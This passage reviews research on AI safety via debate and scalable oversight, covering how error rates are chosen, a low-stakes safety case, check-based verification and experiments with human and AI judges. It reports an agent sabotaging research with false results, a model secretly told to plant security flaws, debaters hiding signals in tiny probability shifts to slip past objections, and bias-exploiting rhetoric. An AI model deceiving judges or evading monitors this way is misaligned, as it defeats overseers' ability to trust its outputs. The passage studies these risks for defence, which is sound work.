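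In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how to choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments can test, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the person's. Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. Sometimes a team of experts with more time can produce better answers, and comparing these with ordinary judgements gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, engineers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

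The second option sets ε by how cautious the system can be while remaining useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. If the system stops being useful when ε reaches 2% and people are wrong about 3% of questions, the proposal's assumption is false. The first option works only if the experts don't make the same systematic errors as ordinary judges.

Wei Dai also doubted that many true claims could still win a debate after the change. In his example, the question is whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and the judge is an oracle that is always right about such questions. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can mark every one of them, and Alice cannot win even when she is right. Irving did not address this example in his reply.

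Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. This is a problem for any fixed ε, because a debater may be able to raise the error rate during the debate.

### A safety case for low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Engineers train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works. The case rests on four claims:

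1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small after deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The quality of human judgement matters for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They propose measuring these in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but say the results may not apply to other subjects. They also don't know how low the systematic error needs to be. They exclude questions about values, where they expect more bias, and suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge. Irving's proposal is one way to do this.

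The fourth claim restricts the case to low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. Suppose one bad decision costs at most ρ, and engineers retrain the agent after every k decisions. Given a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions is at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T

If ρ is $100 and k is 50, this comes to $500,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $50 each, leaving out the constant. Over a million decisions, it falls to $5 each. If an agent could cause an irreversible disaster, ρ is too large for the formula to be reassuring. The formula also assumes a perfect training signal, which a judge with blind spots does not provide. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and limit the damage by having the agent work in an isolated data centre that the company resets after each task.

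The company also debates each finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three is 0.1%. But repeating the debate doesn't help when the paper passes because every judge shares the same misconception.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. It would require both better human judgement and evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding arguments that would win during training, and nobody knows how to reliably get that evidence.

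### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that the person's judgements define the truth. In their protocol, an LLM makes a claim with no second debater, and a person tests it through a series of small checks that may give wrong results. If the claim fails any check, it is rejected.

To count as evidence, a check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, there is a quick randomised test of whether a computer has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly, and it catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a wrong result passes one check with probability at most

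1 − c ÷ 2

The evidence starts at 1. Each pass divides it by this number, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1 ÷ δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the LLM adapts its answers. With δ at 5%, and an LLM that always answers adequately, the results are:

| Chance that the person does a check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
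|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

Careless checking makes the person reject more true claims, because every extra check is another chance to fail one by mistake.

The method is less attractive when each check is unlikely to find a violation. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by drawing requirements from a list at random. If the schedule violates only one of 20 requirements, each draw has a 5% chance of finding the violation. Even a perfect checker then needs 59 draws to bring δ down to 5%, although checking the whole list would take only 20 checks.

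The theorem also requires the person to be reliable on every check, whatever the LLM has answered. A judge who is always wrong about 10 of 1,000 questions is 99% reliable on average, but c is zero for those ten. Although random draws prevent the LLM from choosing what the organiser checks, it can still propose a schedule whose only conflict is of a kind the organiser always overlooks.

### Errors of limited size

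Some guarantees tolerate systematic errors on every question, provided each error is small. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, study an agent whose possible actions several overseers score. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

utility − λ × penalty

Here λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the gap between an overseer's scores for the action and for a safe default, such as doing nothing. Both scores in each gap can be wrong, so errors shift the penalty by at most twice the overseers' total error.

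Suppose ten overseers each give scores that are wrong by at most 0.1. Their total error is at most 1, so the penalty shifts by at most 2. If the correct penalty for every harmful action is at least 5, the actual penalty is still at least 3, and the agent avoids all harmful actions if λ is two-thirds larger than it would need to be without the errors. If the correct penalty is only 1.5, the errors could cancel it, and no value of λ would be sure to work.

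Debate theory contains a similar limit. The protocol that Holland and colleagues restate uses a number K to measure how sensitive the final result is to the person's answers. If the probability of each answer is off by at most s, the probability of the final result is off by at most K × s. With K = 2 and s at one percentage point, the final probability is off by at most two points. But if the person always gets even one question wrong, s is 100 points and the limit rises to 200, which guarantees nothing. A judge who is slightly wrong about everything can therefore be safer than one who is completely wrong about ten questions in a thousand.

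Overman and Bayati's method raises λ after each harmful action and lowers it after each harmless one, instead of fixing it in advance. This keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. They tested the method on 300 programming tasks, where ten weaker AI models oversaw a stronger one that had secret instructions to plant a security flaw about half the time. Without oversight, 55% of the accepted code contained a planted flaw. With a target of 5%, the rate was 5.0%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 14%.

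The method needs someone to report afterwards whether each action was harmful. If these reports are off by at most σ, the guaranteed limit on the rate of harm rises by at most σ. A reviewer who never notices one kind of flaw is off by the maximum amount every time that flaw appears.

### True statements that mislead

A correct verdict does not show that a debate left the judge with accurate beliefs. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can win using only true evidence, but choose evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may also form an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated. In the disease problem, both descriptions of the programmes were accurate, yet they led people to opposite choices. A rule against false statements would not prevent a debater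 from choosing between such descriptions.

The theorems of Holland and colleagues cover how much information a debater can pass to the judge about a side question without losing the debate, which is a narrower problem than misleading evidence. In the protocol with stated probabilities, Bob cannot successfully object to small inaccuracies, so Alice can raise every probability slightly to signal one answer to the side question, or lower every probability slightly to signal the other. If each shift is of size Δ, the information conveyed over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until the judge could work out the answer.

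The shifts have to be tiny. For K = 1, the proof that Alice can still win covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ² × T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, so this is mainly a problem for very long computations. As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to the average deviation over many recent steps. This catches an agent that always shifts its figures in the same direction, but it gives the verifier more work. But an agent could keep the average unchanged by raising half its figures and lowering the other half in a prearranged pattern.

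### How people judge in experiments

People's performance with a single AI system is a useful baseline for judging whether debate helps. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, each with two possible answers. Participants answered alone, then questioned an AI model and could change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three of each person's four questions.

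Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer, so their own judgement made the result slightly worse. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though they did better on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

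Full debates have produced better results when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites an earlier study in which non-expert judges answered 88% of difficult reading comprehension questions correctly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people who already had beliefs about the subject. The study collected 507 human judgements on ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Roughly half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

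| What people read or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A conversation with one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with the single adviser is slightly uneven. People who read a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, so answering at random would have raised their accuracy by nearly nine points. Those who spoke to the adviser started just above 50%, so guessing would not have raised theirs. Voting helped, but discussing the debate in a group did not. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

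Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges, which matters for a safety case that relies on a model imitating human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8% when Claude was given false beliefs through its instructions.

Style can also persuade people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias: an early claim that influences how people judge later ones, a logical fallacy, needless jargon or extra length. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

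The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). An honest debater who would otherwise win 55% of verdicts would win only about 46% against an opponent who used them. Estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment included only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric may have less effect.

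A debater trained over many rounds to win might learn which mistakes its judges make and exploit them. The debaters in both 2026 experiments followed written instructions and had no chance to learn this. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore describe average debates, not the worst ones a debater could cause.
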